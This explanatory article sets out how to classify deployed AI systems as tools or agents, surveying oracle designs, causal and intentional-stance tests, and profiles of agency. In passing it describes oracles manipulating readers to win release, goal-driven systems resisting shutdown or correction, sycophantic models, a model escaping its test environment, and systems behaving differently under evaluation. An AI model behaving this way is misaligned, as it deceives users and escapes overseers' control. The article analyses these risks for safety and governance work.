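# Classifying deployed AI systems as tools or agents by formal tests of goal-directedness

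## Tools, agents and two ways of telling them apart

In AI safety and policy, "tool" and "agent" name two kinds of AI system. Roughly, a tool supplies information or does a fixed job, and an agent pursues an outcome. It matters which products are called agents because people are more cautious about agents, but the terms are harder to apply than to define.

A streaming site's video recommender can only choose the order in which videos appear. But if the company trained it to increase the hours each viewer watches over the coming months, it may have learned to favour videos that bring people back, including videos that change what they like. By contrast, a maintenance script that deletes all files older than thirty days from one folder every night follows a single rule, even though nobody checks the deletions. If someone moves the old files to another folder, the script will not search for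 them there.

One can sort this pair by output channel, meaning the kinds of output a system can produce, from text answers to unattended actions in other software. The script then appears to need closer watching. One can also sort by goal-directedness, the degree to which a system's behaviour is organised around bringing about an outcome, and then the recommender appears to need it more. Under this second scheme, a tool is a system whose behaviour an observer can explain adequately as a response to inputs, without mentioning a goal, whether its own or one that somebody gave it. An agent is a system whose own planning or training has selected its behaviour for its effects on an outcome. The classification applies to the deployed system, meaning the whole product in use, with its model, instructions, memory, surrounding software and any retraining loop.

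Much current writing relies on the output channel to tell tools from agents. The legal scholar Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, calls language models "copilots" that produce content on request and AI agents "autopilots" that take actions by themselves. His leading example is OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, which orders groceries and books flights by typing and clicking in a web browser. Kolt's description also mentions goals, so it mixes the two schemes, as did the argument that made the distinction well known in AI safety.

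### Tool AI and the oracle

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of very capable AI. He understood the Institute to expect that such an AI would have a built-in score for how good the world is and would reshape the world to raise it. He objected that ordinary software does not work like this. Google Maps scores several routes on things like distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The user can ignore it, and nothing in the program would lead it to trick anyone into taking a particular road.

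Karnofsky described the difference using two short programs with the same first step, which is to calculate the action that would maximise some parameter, given a fixed body of data. The agent then executes that action, while the tool tells the user what the action is, what it would probably cause along the way, and which alternatives also score well. Programmers can replace one second step with the other wherever they can separate the calculation from the execution, and Karnofsky thought that most or all modern software allowed this. For example, IBM's Watson could play *Jeopardy!* or just list its candidate answers with their scores. One objection is that good scoring may require gathering more data, which is already a kind of action. Karnofsky replied that a tool takes its data as given and can report what further data would help.

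The oracle is a related idea, and LessWrong's wiki entry *Oracle AI* credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the name. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) define an oracle as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions, and they find that even this restricted design is considerably difficult to control. Karnofsky took care to separate his proposal from theirs. As he read the literature, an oracle was an agent with a goal, confined to a narrow output channel. His tool had no goal and so needed no confinement. Its safety therefore depends on the absence of goal-directedness, rather than on the output channel as an oracle's does.

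Karnofsky's swap works best where developers wrote the two steps as separate pieces of code. A recommender trained on viewing time may not have separate steps, because training has built the parameter into the network and the list of videos is both the calculation and the report. The summarising step can also reintroduce maximising. Many summaries are possible, and if the developers reward the ones after which users behave in a certain way, the system is again maximising, this time through its choice of summary.

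In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) formalised the worry about restricted outputs in a small model. They assume perfect confinement, so the oracle can affect the world only through its answers. They also assume that the oracle is arbitrarily capable, that at least one possible answer would lead its users to release it, and that release earns the highest reward. An oracle that maximises reward will therefore give an answer that gets it released. This result follows almost directly from deliberately pessimistic assumptions, so the model can't be used to estimate how often real systems have such incentives. It does show that a system with a narrow output channel can still optimise the world outside it.

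Each of their two remedies changes a different one of the two properties. The "counterfactual oracle" keeps its full range of answers but has no incentive to influence its readers. Occasionally, at random, nobody gets to read the answer, and an automatic checker scores it against later events. In all other cases the reward is zero, so influencing readers cannot increase it. The "low-bandwidth oracle" still has the incentive, but it must pick from a short list of answers that its users believe to be harmless, in the extreme case yes or no. Its reward must depend on one answer at a time, because otherwise a series of individually harmless answers might add up to something harmful.

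A toy experiment by Armstrong and O'Rourke shows that the problem can arise in a very simple system. A small neural network forecasts the profits of 26 fictional companies. If a forecast is published, the company earns 70% of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore makes 7.8 if the published forecast is 6. A forecaster scored on accuracy after publication would do best to announce 10.5, because the company would then earn exactly that. This incentive arises because the score depends on a world the forecast has already changed, and it requires no wish to escape. The counterfactual version avoids the incentive, but its error fell to zero only for unread forecasts and stayed above zero for published ones. Armstrong and O'Rourke cite news aggregators, which feed readers stories that confirm their views, as weak present-day cases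 of manipulative oracles.

A second line of reply to Karnofsky concerns what people will choose to build. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay on gwern.net, argues that systems able to act will be better at acting than systems that only inform, and so will win economically. The post *Tools want to become agents* adds that when someone asks a tool for the best plan given all available resources, those resources include the AI itself, which is unusually effective, so the best plan may be one that the AI carries out. In a model of economic growth from 2025 to 2045, RAND compares a "Tool World" with an "Agent World" and finds that annual growth averages 3.8 percentage points higher in the Agent World. RAND assumes that the safety problems have already been solved, so the figure reflects the economic incentive to build agents but not the risks. If incentives do favor agents, a product's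 output channel is likely to widen after launch, and a classification made at launch will become outdated.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an If Anyone Builds It page accompanying a book on AI risk, makes the corresponding claim about goals, that training for effectiveness tends to make systems more driven, whatever their engineers want. Its evidence is largely anecdotes, such as one about an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment to repair a broken test.

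### Why a goal might make a system dangerous

Sorting by goal-directedness would be an academic exercise if goals made no difference to risk. The usual reason for thinking that they do is an argument that goes back to Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012, under the name of instrumental convergence. With its premises written out, it runs roughly like this:

1. The system's behaviour is organised around bringing about some outcome.
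2. For a wide range of outcomes and situations, the same few means improve the chances of success: staying in operation, holding resources and information, keeping one's options open, keeping one's goal unaltered.
3. A system organised around an outcome, and capable enough to find such means, will tend to use them.
4. So the system will tend to acquire these means and to resist obstacles such as shutdown or correction, even if nobody knows what its goal is.

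The second premise is hard to deny. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a robot cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. The argument depends most on the third premise, which is also the focus of recent criticism. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates the claim that certain means would help with many goals from the claim that agents are likely to pursue those means. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but that he would not necessarily rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. In a companion paper, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) applies the point to self-preservation. Staying switched on may serve one of a system's goals but conflict with another, such as respect for what people want, so the conclusion requires assumptions about all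 of the system's goals and their weights. Concluding that the outcome would be catastrophic requires a further premise about how far the system would go.

Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) partly defends the instrumental convergence thesis. He models ignorance about an agent's goal by drawing the goal at random, with no outcome favoured in advance, and asks whether the agent would more likely than not pursue a given means. He assumes that the agent chooses the option with the best average result, judged by its own goal, which he admits is a substantive assumption. Under several definitions of power, he finds that the agent would more likely than not pursue it. But in many situations none of these definitions can rank the agent's options, so the result predicts nothing. It predicts more when near-absolute power is within the agent's reach. *Questioning Instrumental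 Convergence in RLVR* (2026) also treats the thesis as conditional, one that may hold for some systems under some conditions.

When used to classify systems, a formal test of goal-directedness addresses only the first premise. It does not establish whether useful means are within the system's reach or whether the system can find them. A chess program, for example, pursues only checkmate and has nothing to acquire except pieces. What a system can reach depends largely on its outputs, so the output channel matters to the argument even for someone who thinks goals are the underlying problem.

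### Five grades of output channel

Asking whether a system can act is too coarse a test for current products, many of which do several things at once. A scale of five grades, ordered by how much a person still has to do before the output has any effect, is detailed enough for recommenders, chatbots and coding assistants.

| Grade | What the system can put out | What a person still has to do | Example |
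|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | Text, numbers or images in reply to a request | Read it and decide what, if anything, to do | A chatbot explains a tax form |
| Rankings | An order or selection among options that others supplied | Choose, usually from near the top | A video feed |
| Proposals | A specific action, worked out and ready for use | Carry it out | A coding assistant displays a change for the programmer to paste in |
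| Actions that need approval | An action that the system can perform itself | Confirm it | An assistant asks before running a command |
| Unattended actions | An action that the system can perform itself | Nothing | The nightly deletion script |

A system belongs to the highest grade that its settings allow. An assistant that asks before every command moves from the fourth grade to the fifth once its user clicks "always allow". Autoplay has a similar effect on a recommender, because the top-ranked video starts without anyone choosing it. Kolt's line between copilots and autopilots falls roughly at the boundary between proposals and actions.

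The grades count human steps and do not measure harm. A ranking that reaches a hundred million people can do more damage than a script that empties a folder of temporary files. The grades also do not record how much a system can express. An oracle limited to yes or no and a chatbot that writes long essays have the same grade because both give answers.

### Policy, utility function, causal graph, intervention

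A product's settings and permissions are usually enough to identify its output channel. Assessing goal-directedness requires more theory, and a small example from *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces the idea. A mouse stands in the middle of a corridor, and a piece of cheese is equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse perceives which side the cheese is on, then moves left or right.

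The mouse's policy is the rule, possibly random, that maps its observations to its actions. For example, the mouse might move towards the cheese with probability 0.8. A recommender's policy is its rule for turning data about a viewer into a ranked list.

A utility function is a numerical score over outcomes that stands for a hypothesised goal. If the hypothesis is that the mouse is after the cheese, getting it scores +1 and missing it scores −1. The mouse's policy then averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, compared with 0 for a mouse that moves at random and 1 for one that never misses. The utility function is part of the observer's hypothesis and need not exist inside the mouse, so a good fit proves little on its own. Karnofsky remarked in passing, about Google Maps, that one could fit a utility function to any set of actions. The deletion script, for example, perfectly maximises a score of one point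 for each night it follows its rule. A useful test must therefore require more than a goal that fits the behaviour.

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first directly influences the second. In the mouse example, the position of the cheese affects the mouse's move, and the two together determine whether the mouse eats. Eating is the target variable, the outcome being tested as a possible goal. Likewise, for the recommender, the viewer's history affects the ranking, and both affect next month's viewing.

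An intervention sets one variable, overriding its usual causes, and leaves the rest of the graph to work as before. Someone who sees the mouse go left can infer that the cheese is on the left with probability 0.8, but someone who intervenes by putting the mouse on the left learns nothing about the cheese, which is there half the time. Similarly, viewers who saw cooking videos and later watched more of them may have liked cooking all along, so measuring the ranking's effect requires changing the ranking.

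The formal tests built from these parts fall into three families. Intentional-stance tests, named after an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's, measure whether a hypothesised goal predicts the system's behaviour better than chance, or better than a description of its mechanism. Causal tests change the effects of the system's actions, let the system learn of the change, and check whether it behaves differently. Behavioural tests for language models compare a model's performance on a task with what its separately measured abilities would allow.

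## Deciding what is being classified and what form the verdict takes

Before running any of these tests, the tester has to decide which parts of the product belong to the system, which outcomes might be its goals, how long to observe the system, and what kind of answer counts as a verdict. Two testers who decide differently can apply the same test to the same product and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

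In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that testers cannot avoid such decisions. On the common definition they start from, a system has agency if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. Checking any of these conditions requires the tester to make a choice first. A person holding a stick may or may not count as one system with the stick. Whether a system is the source of an action depends on which variables the tester puts in the causal graph. Some goal fits any behaviour, even the deletion script's, so the tester needs a principle for dismissing trivial goals. And a rule that always gives the same output for the same input can count as adaptive, because its output varies with its input, or as fixed, because the rule never changes.

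Abel and colleagues call a full set of these commitments a reference frame. Their argument is philosophical, without a formal proof. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that it makes agency a property of someone's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. This matters less for classification than it seems, because a verdict such as "an agent, given this boundary and this target" can still be right or wrong, and other people can check it. Speed also depends on a reference frame, and speed limits work because everyone measures speed against the road. Abel and colleagues also call the commitments arbitrary, but their examples show only that several frames are possible. Some frames may still suit a given purpose better than others.

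### Weights, scaffold and training loop

Where the system's boundary is drawn has the largest effect on the verdict. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently, and applies this definition to a thermostat. Suppose someone alters the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches it on whenever the room is cold, making the room colder. The thermostat has not adapted, so it is not an agent. But if its designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would have built a thermostat that switches it on when the room is too warm. The thermostat and its designers together do adapt, so that larger system is an agent.

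The same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results. Developers usually freeze the policy once training ends. If its actions later have different effects, the policy stays the same, and only retraining in the changed environment would produce a different one. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the resulting policy. They add that identifying goal-directed behaviour often requires including the process that created the system, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from it.

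If testers always included the creation process, the test would no longer separate agents from tools. The nightly deletion script would count as an agent, since its programmer would have written it differently if the delete command had worked differently. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper *Discovering agents*, a reader raised a similar problem by asking whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. A co-author replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it inherits its agency from evolution, as a thermostat does from its designers. The co-author contrasted both with "proper agents" such as humans, who can adapt without evolving again, but called these thoughts half-developed.

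For deployed products, a workable rule is to include whatever keeps changing the system without a person redesigning it. This covers a weekly retraining loop but not the engineers who decide what to train for.

A hypothetical coding assistant shows how much depends on this. Suppose that a command which used to install a software package now removes it.

- **Model weights alone.** The weights are numbers that training has fixed. Given the same request, the model assigns the same probabilities to the same replies, so it goes on proposing the old command. On the definition of Kenton and colleagues it is not an agent with respect to getting the package installed.
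- **Model plus scaffold.** The scaffold is the software that lets a language model act in repeated steps, call other programs and keep notes. It runs the command, finds that the package is missing and passes the error message back to the model, which tries another way of installing it. The weights are the same as before, but this larger system has changed what it does because its action had a different effect.
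- **Product plus retraining loop.** Suppose instead that the assistant only displays commands and never sees an error. Users start rejecting the old command, the company retrains the model on their rejections, and some weeks later the assistant proposes a command that works. The product has adapted, although no single conversation would reveal it.

The verdict on the weights needs a qualification because, as MacDermott, Fox and colleagues point out in *Agency from a causal perspective*, people can teach a language model some things in the prompt. If the user writes that the old command now removes packages, even the bare model will probably suggest something else. One tester may call this adaptation, while another may say the model is a fixed function from text to text that has merely received a different text.

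Kenton and colleagues explain adaptation using repeated trials, in which a mouse returns to the same small maze many times and can learn only from earlier visits. For a chatbot, the tester has to define a trial. A frozen model can learn from one trial to the next if each trial is a single message within a conversation, but not if each trial is a whole conversation and the product has no memory. In the LessWrong discussion, Roman Leventov criticised the assumption that a policy stays constant within a trial, since people can change their policy after a single event. A language model can do much the same after reading a correction halfway through a conversation.

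Drawing the system's boundary too tightly can also hide a goal. In a common reinforcement learning design, one component, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring, and another, the actor, takes the action with the highest prediction. The critic aims only to predict accurately, and the actor only to follow the critic's advice. Kenton and colleagues describe an apparently reasonable diagram that treats the critic as the only agent. An analyst who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence its reward. Treating the actor and critic as one unit reveals that influence. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), a position paper that reports no experiment, argues more generally that a whole system can have a kind of agency that its simpler parts lack. The actor and critic are a clear, small example. A tester could make the same mistake with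 a product that divides its work between a planning model and a program that carries out the plans.

### Which outcome, and over how long

A verdict also depends on which variables the analyst includes. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory builds it, and its reading is either correct or not. An analyst who includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the correctness of the reading finds that someone chose the blueprint to get correct readings. If the analyst leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer appears as the decision. If the analyst leaves out the correctness of the reading, the blueprint is still the decision, but its goal seems to be a certain kind of thermometer. All three descriptions are reasonable, but they differ on what the goal is.

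In practice, an intermediate step can look like the final goal. If a recommender promotes clicks only because they lead to subscriptions, and the tester measures clicks but not subscriptions, the test will identify clicks as the goal. MEG, which scores how much better than chance a goal predicts a policy, also depends on which variables the tester chooses. In the LessWrong discussion of *Discovering Agents*, a co-author wrote that merging variables would probably change only where the analysis finds agency, not whether it finds any, but had no results to show this. The paper itself, however, warns that the level of detail may affect whether the method discovers agents.

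Kenton and colleagues advise testers to choose variables that matter to them and that they know how to measure and set. Some of the outcomes that worry people most are hard to set. A streaming company, for example, can measure viewers' political opinions with a survey but can hardly set them. It may have to use a narrower target, such as the share of political videos that viewers choose for themselves a month later. From a verdict about that target, the company could conclude little about opinions in general.

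The tester must also choose two periods, one for the system to adapt and one for the outcome. MacDermott and colleagues note that adaptation happens at very different speeds. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may grow thicker fur over many generations. In an invented example, a streaming site changes its player so that long videos start to drive viewers away. Long videos fill 60% of the top places in the feed at the time of the change. The share is the same a day later, because the company retrains the recommender only once a week, but it falls to 25% after eight weeks. A tester who stops after a day will therefore miss the adaptation. Kenton and colleagues assume that measurement happens after learning has settled, which for complete precision would take infinitely many trials.

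The period over which an outcome is measured can change the verdict, even if the system has had plenty of time to adapt. A recommender may rank videos to get a click within the next minute while doing nothing to increase viewing over the next month. It would then be an agent with respect to immediate clicks but a tool with respect to monthly viewing. A report that it "is an agent" is therefore incomplete unless it states the target and the period.

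### Systems that receive their goal as an instruction

Chatbots and coding assistants are usually goal-conditional systems, which take their goal as part of their input. Testing such a system without its instruction can hide all of its goal-directedness. In a hypothetical example, half the users of a writing assistant ask it to shorten their text and half ask it to lengthen it, and it always obeys by cutting or adding 200 words. The average change in length is zero. A tester who knows the original texts but not the requests can predict the direction of a change no better than chance, so neither "make texts shorter" nor "make texts longer" works as a hypothesis about the assistant's goal. If the tester includes the instruction, the requested goal predicts the direction of every change.

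A tester can also change the instruction, leave everything else the same, and see whether the system's behaviour shifts to pursue the new goal. MacDermott and colleagues call this property retargetability and treat it as one of the dimensions on which agency varies by degree. A route planner can be retargeted only to new destinations, whereas a chatbot can switch from shortening texts to planning a wedding.

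A positive result shows that the system pursues the goal it has been given. To find out whether it also has a goal that stays the same across users, the tester needs a separate test that varies the instruction and looks for an outcome the system keeps promoting. MacDermott and colleagues describe a sycophantic language model that shifts its answers to match each user's politics, and suggest that it may be aiming at the user's approval or at more reward. If a model tailors its answers to please the user whether the request is for an essay, a diagnosis or a business plan, the user's approval is a target variable separate from the assigned task.

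Testers also need to account for the company's own standing instructions, which users often can't see. A shopping assistant instructed to favour the company's brands will appear to pursue those sales whatever a customer requests. The tester can find out where the behaviour comes from by removing the instruction and testing again. But the classification applies to the deployed system, so the verdict should come from the test with the instruction in place.

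### Yes or no, a degree, or a profile

The final choice is what the test should report. The basic causal test of Kenton and colleagues gives a yes or no answer to whether a variable is a decision in pursuit of some goal, while MEG gives a degree. MacDermott and colleagues list eight dimensions, including how many options a system has, how much it influences its surroundings, how quickly it adapts and how consistently it pursues the same goal. They point out that AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, is more consistent than a human but has far fewer options. Ranking the two on one scale would require deciding how to weigh consistency against the number of options.

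Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, argues that people now use "agent" for such different things that the confusion hampers research and may mislead policymakers. At one AI conference, one paper used the word for language models arranged in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, and another used it for systems that learned to play hide and seek by reinforcement learning. Companies also define it differently. Anthropic has defined agents as systems in which language models direct their own processes and use of tools, while the software company LangChain requires only that a language model decide the control flow of an application. Under either definition, a conventional recommender cannot be an agent because it contains no language model.

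Bent proposes a verdict in two stages. To count as an agent, a system must have a lasting and measurable effect on its environment, pursue goals (which may come from outside the system) through multi-step planning, and keep track of the state of its environment between interactions. Systems that pass then receive a level (threshold, intermediate or advanced) on each of five dimensions: interaction with the environment, complexity of goal-directed behaviour, coherence over time, learning, and autonomy. Bent excludes simple chatbots and treats recommenders and language models with tools as borderline cases whose classification depends on the details of the product.

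Bent's proposal and a causal test can classify the same system differently. A recommender that learned to increase viewing but does no multi-step planning fails Bent's second requirement, even if its retraining loop adapts to viewers' reactions and so passes the causal test of Kenton and colleagues. Bent's first requirement also makes the output channel part of the definition of an agent, which makes it harder to ask later whether goals or outputs are the better guide to risk.

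Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe each system by a profile with four dimensions, each running from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the ability to act without outside direction, on a scale adapted from the one for self-driving cars. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with how much that environment matters. A system with limited powers in the physical world scores 3, and so does one with intermediate powers that must work through people. Goal complexity rises from pursuing a single goal directly to balancing many subgoals, and at the top to generating new goals. Generality rises from a single task to everything that human minds can do. They score four systems:

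| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo chooses its moves without help, but it affects only a simulated board, and its single goal requires a complicated sequence of moves. ChatGPT-3.5 can influence the world only through its readers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores one point higher on efficacy because it could operate other software, and one point higher on goal complexity because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel judged its reasoning stronger. The Waymo car moves through real traffic and must balance safety, speed and comfort, but it can only drive. These scores are judgements based on descriptions of the systems, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say measuring the dimensions consistently will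 take further work.

None of the four dimensions is goal-directedness. AlphaGo gets the table's lowest score for goal complexity because winning at Go is a single goal, yet its play is directed at winning about as fully as any behaviour could be. A formal test of goal-directedness could therefore add a fifth column to the table.

A profile can show differences that a single number would hide. The Waymo car scores higher than Claude on autonomy and efficacy but lower on generality. Adding up the scores puts the car ahead by 14 to 13, but counting generality three times puts Claude ahead by 19 to 18, and the profiles give no basis for choosing between the two sums. A developer or an inspector can still use the profiles to decide where to act, for example by limiting which programs Claude may call, which would lower its efficacy without affecting its general usefulness as a source of answers.

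A proposal from CodeX, Stanford's centre for legal informatics, starts with a profile and then turns it into a single level. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, treat intentionality as a pattern of behaviour and make no claim about consciousness. Evaluators would give the system planning problems, tasks that require several tools, and interruptions, and then score it from 0 to 4 on each of five qualities:

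- purpose, or behaviour organised around a stable objective
- foresight, or anticipating later consequences
- volition, or starting actions that nobody requested
- temporal commitment, or keeping to a plan over time and despite interruptions
- coherence, or steps and explanations that fit together

The average of the five scores sets the level. Averages below 1 give level 0, those from 1 up to 2 give level 1, those from 2 up to 3 give level 2, those from 3 up to 3.6 give level 3, and anything higher gives level 4.

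Chiappetta and Mahari illustrate their method with a hypothetical assistant that drafts and revises commercial contracts for a lawyer. They estimate its average at about 3.0, which puts it at level 3, and suggest that the lawyer should have to approve its key clauses. A small change in scoring could change that level. If an evaluator scored one of the five qualities a point lower, an average of 3.0 would fall to 2.8 and the assistant would drop to level 2. Averaging can also give unlike systems the same level. In an invented example, a system that scores 3 for every quality averages 3.0, and so does one that scores 0 for volition, 3 for coherence and 4 for the other three, although only the first starts work that nobody asked for. Chiappetta and Mahari call their cut-offs provisional and say that nobody has yet validated the method. They also warn that a system might behave differently under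 evaluation than in use.

A regulator still needs some cut-offs, because a company has to know whether it must register a product, and a court has to know whether the company broke the rule. With a profile alone, each company could argue that its product's low scores matter more than its high ones. But applying a single cut-off to a poor measurement also has drawbacks, and *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) says that regulators still lack tools for measuring a system's agency.

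One compromise is to keep the profile and attach a separate cut-off to each duty. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel come close to this when they suggest periodic review for systems with restricted autonomy and continuous monitoring for highly autonomous ones, and tie the strictness of safety requirements to efficacy. Each duty would then have a clear trigger, and nobody would have to decide how to weigh autonomy against generality. However, having more cut-offs would probably lead to more disputes about borderline scores.

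### A specification sheet

Testers can write these decisions down before collecting data, so that nobody can adjust the boundary or the target afterwards to get a preferred result. They also need to specify a rival explanation, to rule out goals that fit only trivially. Suppose a recommender simply shows viewers more of what resembles their past viewing. The hypothesis that it maximises viewing time will predict its rankings much better than chance, since people tend to watch more of what they already like. But the hypothesis may predict the rankings no better than the similarity rule does, in which case the recommender counts as a tool.

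Verdicts also become outdated as systems change. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel ask when a changed system becomes a different agent, and they favour regularly reassessing each deployment. Giving a model tools, memory or better reasoning, or building it into a service with hundreds of millions of users, can change its profile even though the underlying model stays the same. The sheet should therefore name the events that require a new test.

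The sheet below is for an invented video recommender, and all its numbers are invented.

| Decision | Entry |
|---|---|
| Boundary | The ranking model, the stored viewer histories, the software that selects candidate videos, and the weekly retraining on viewing logs. The company's engineers and the people who make the videos are outside. |
| Instruction | Viewers give none. The training objective stays as the company set it throughout the test. |
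| Targets | Minutes watched in the same session; hours watched over the following 28 days. |
| Time to adapt | Twelve weeks, which allows twelve rounds of retraining. |
| Rival explanation | The system ranks videos by their similarity to what the viewer has already watched. |
| Form of verdict | Yes or no for each target, with the measured sizes alongside. |
| Threshold | "Agent" for a target if two things hold. The target predicts rankings in new sessions at least 5% more accurately than the similarity rule does. And when the company changes which videos increase the target, the share of those videos in the top ten places moves in the matching direction by at least 10 percentage points more than in an unchanged copy of the system, retrained on its own separate group of viewers. |
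| Events that require a retest | A new training objective or retraining schedule; a new source of data about viewers; autoplay switched on by default; the addition of a chat assistant; a tenfold increase in viewers; otherwise, twelve months since the last test. |

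## The intentional-stance test: does a goal predict the behaviour better than a mechanism?

Almost any behaviour fits some goal, so a tester needs a reason to take a particular goal seriously. For Dennett, that reason is predictive success. His account starts from three stances, or ways of predicting what a thing will do.

From the physical stance, the observer predicts a thing's behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) quotes Dennett's description of this as "the standard laborious method of the physical sciences". From the design stance, the observer skips the physics and assumes that the thing will do what it was designed to do. *Taking the Design Stance to Language and Intentionality* (McCarthy, 1990) repeats Dennett's example of a traveller who sets an alarm clock in a motel and wakes to it without thinking about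 how it keeps time. From the intentional stance, the observer treats the thing as a rational agent and predicts that it will do what it ought to do given its beliefs and desires. People who play chess against a computer usually reason this way. They expect it to take an undefended queen because that helps it to win, without needing to know anything about its circuits or code.

As MacDermott and colleagues summarise Dennett's view, an observer is justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so is useful for predicting its behaviour. Dennett's position is less simple than the claim that goals exist only in the eye of the observer. *True Believers* (1981) describes two opposing views of belief. On one, whether a person has a certain belief is a fact about their insides, like whether they have caught a certain virus. On the other, it is like whether they have style or talent. Dennett takes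 something from each view, arguing that belief is a perfectly objective phenomenon but that an observer can detect it only by taking the intentional stance.

To support this, Dennett imagines a Martian who can predict everything humans do from physics alone. An Earthling makes one of the same predictions from what the people involved believe and want, and the Martian cannot see why this shortcut works. Many different sequences of movements would have led to the same result, and the physical description does not show what they have in common. In a passage quoted on Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, Dennett writes that such patterns "impose themselves, not quite inexorably but with great vigor".

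The philosopher Jonathan Bennett asked when a goal adds anything to an account of the mechanism. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, he points out that an animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many cues, and that a physiological account is unlikely to find anything that all these behaviours share and the animal's other behaviours lack. Their common feature is the goal of getting food. By this standard, we hardly need a goal to explain a thermostat, because one simple mechanism accounts for everything it does.

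### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turned the comparison of stances into a calculation, leaving out the design stance. They describe a system in two ways. As a device, it follows a rule that leads directly from inputs to outputs. As an agent, it has a utility function and chooses actions that score well on it. The tester doesn't know which rule or which utility function to consider, so each hypothesis is a mixture, a weighted average over many candidates. If D is the probability that the device mixture gives to the observed behaviour, and A is the probability that the agent mixture gives to it, and the tester starts with no preference between them, Bayes' rule gives:

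> P(agent, given the behaviour) = A / (A + D)

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, in which a triangle moves up, down, left or right. Under the device rules, each move depends only on what is directly in front of the triangle (a wall, an empty cell or one of the balloons) and on its last move. That makes 24 situations, and since a rule can assign any of the four moves to each, there are about 280 trillion rules. There are far fewer agent hypotheses. Under each, the triangle is heading for one of the four balloons by a shortest route, with some unknown rate of mistakes.

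The results below are negative log likelihoods. Each is the natural logarithm of the probability that a mixture gave to the observed moves, with the sign reversed. Lower is better, and a difference of 1 means one hypothesis made the moves about 2.7 times as probable as the other.

| What the triangle does | Device | Agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
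| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

For the straight path, the difference of 6.85 gives odds of e^6.85, or about 940 to 1, in favour of an agent. These odds assume that agent and device start with equal weights. A tester who initially thought a device 1,000 times more likely than an agent would end up almost undecided.

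The circular path shows how the device mixture gets a good score. The first time the triangle meets a situation, the mixture gives each of the four moves a probability of 1/4. If the triangle made the same move all n previous times, that move gets (n + 1)/(n + 4), which is 2/5 the second time and 1/2 the third. A circle that repeats four situations six or seven times each would score about 18.1 under this rule (lower is better), close to the reported 18.01. The agent mixture does badly because a circling triangle keeps moving away from whichever balloon is assumed to be its goal.

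An agent does not have to be efficient to pass the test. The test still classified the triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon as an agent, at odds of about 98,000 to 1, because the balloon is hard to reach and few simple reactions would have led the triangle there.

The wall-following path is less clear-cut than its score suggests. Orseau and colleagues remark that one might be tempted to say that the triangle wants to avoid walls, but the four goals they tested involve only balloons. The verdict "device" means that the reactive rules predicted the path better than those four goals did.

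The formula also classifies random movement as a device, with a probability of 0.92, but neither description predicts the movement well. Giving every move a probability of 1/4 would have scored 138.6, better than both mixtures. The formula divides all the probability between two hypotheses, so it can strongly favour one even when both are poor. Anyone using it to classify a product as a tool should therefore also check that the favoured mechanism predicts the behaviour better than chance.

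The path with two destinations tests whether a system that changes its goal still counts as an agent. The triangle appears to head for the magenta balloon, then turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. If the agent hypothesis allows only one goal, its score is 92.14, much worse than the device's 64.49, because half the journey looks like a mistake whichever balloon the tester picks. Orseau and colleagues therefore let the goal change with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t, so changes become less likely over time. The agent's score then improves to 30.30. If the goal never changes, allowing for changes worsens the score only slightly, by at most about 4.6 over 100 steps. A goal-conditional system also changes its goal each time its user gives a new instruction, although a tester who includes the instruction can predict the change.

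### When the tester already has the mechanism

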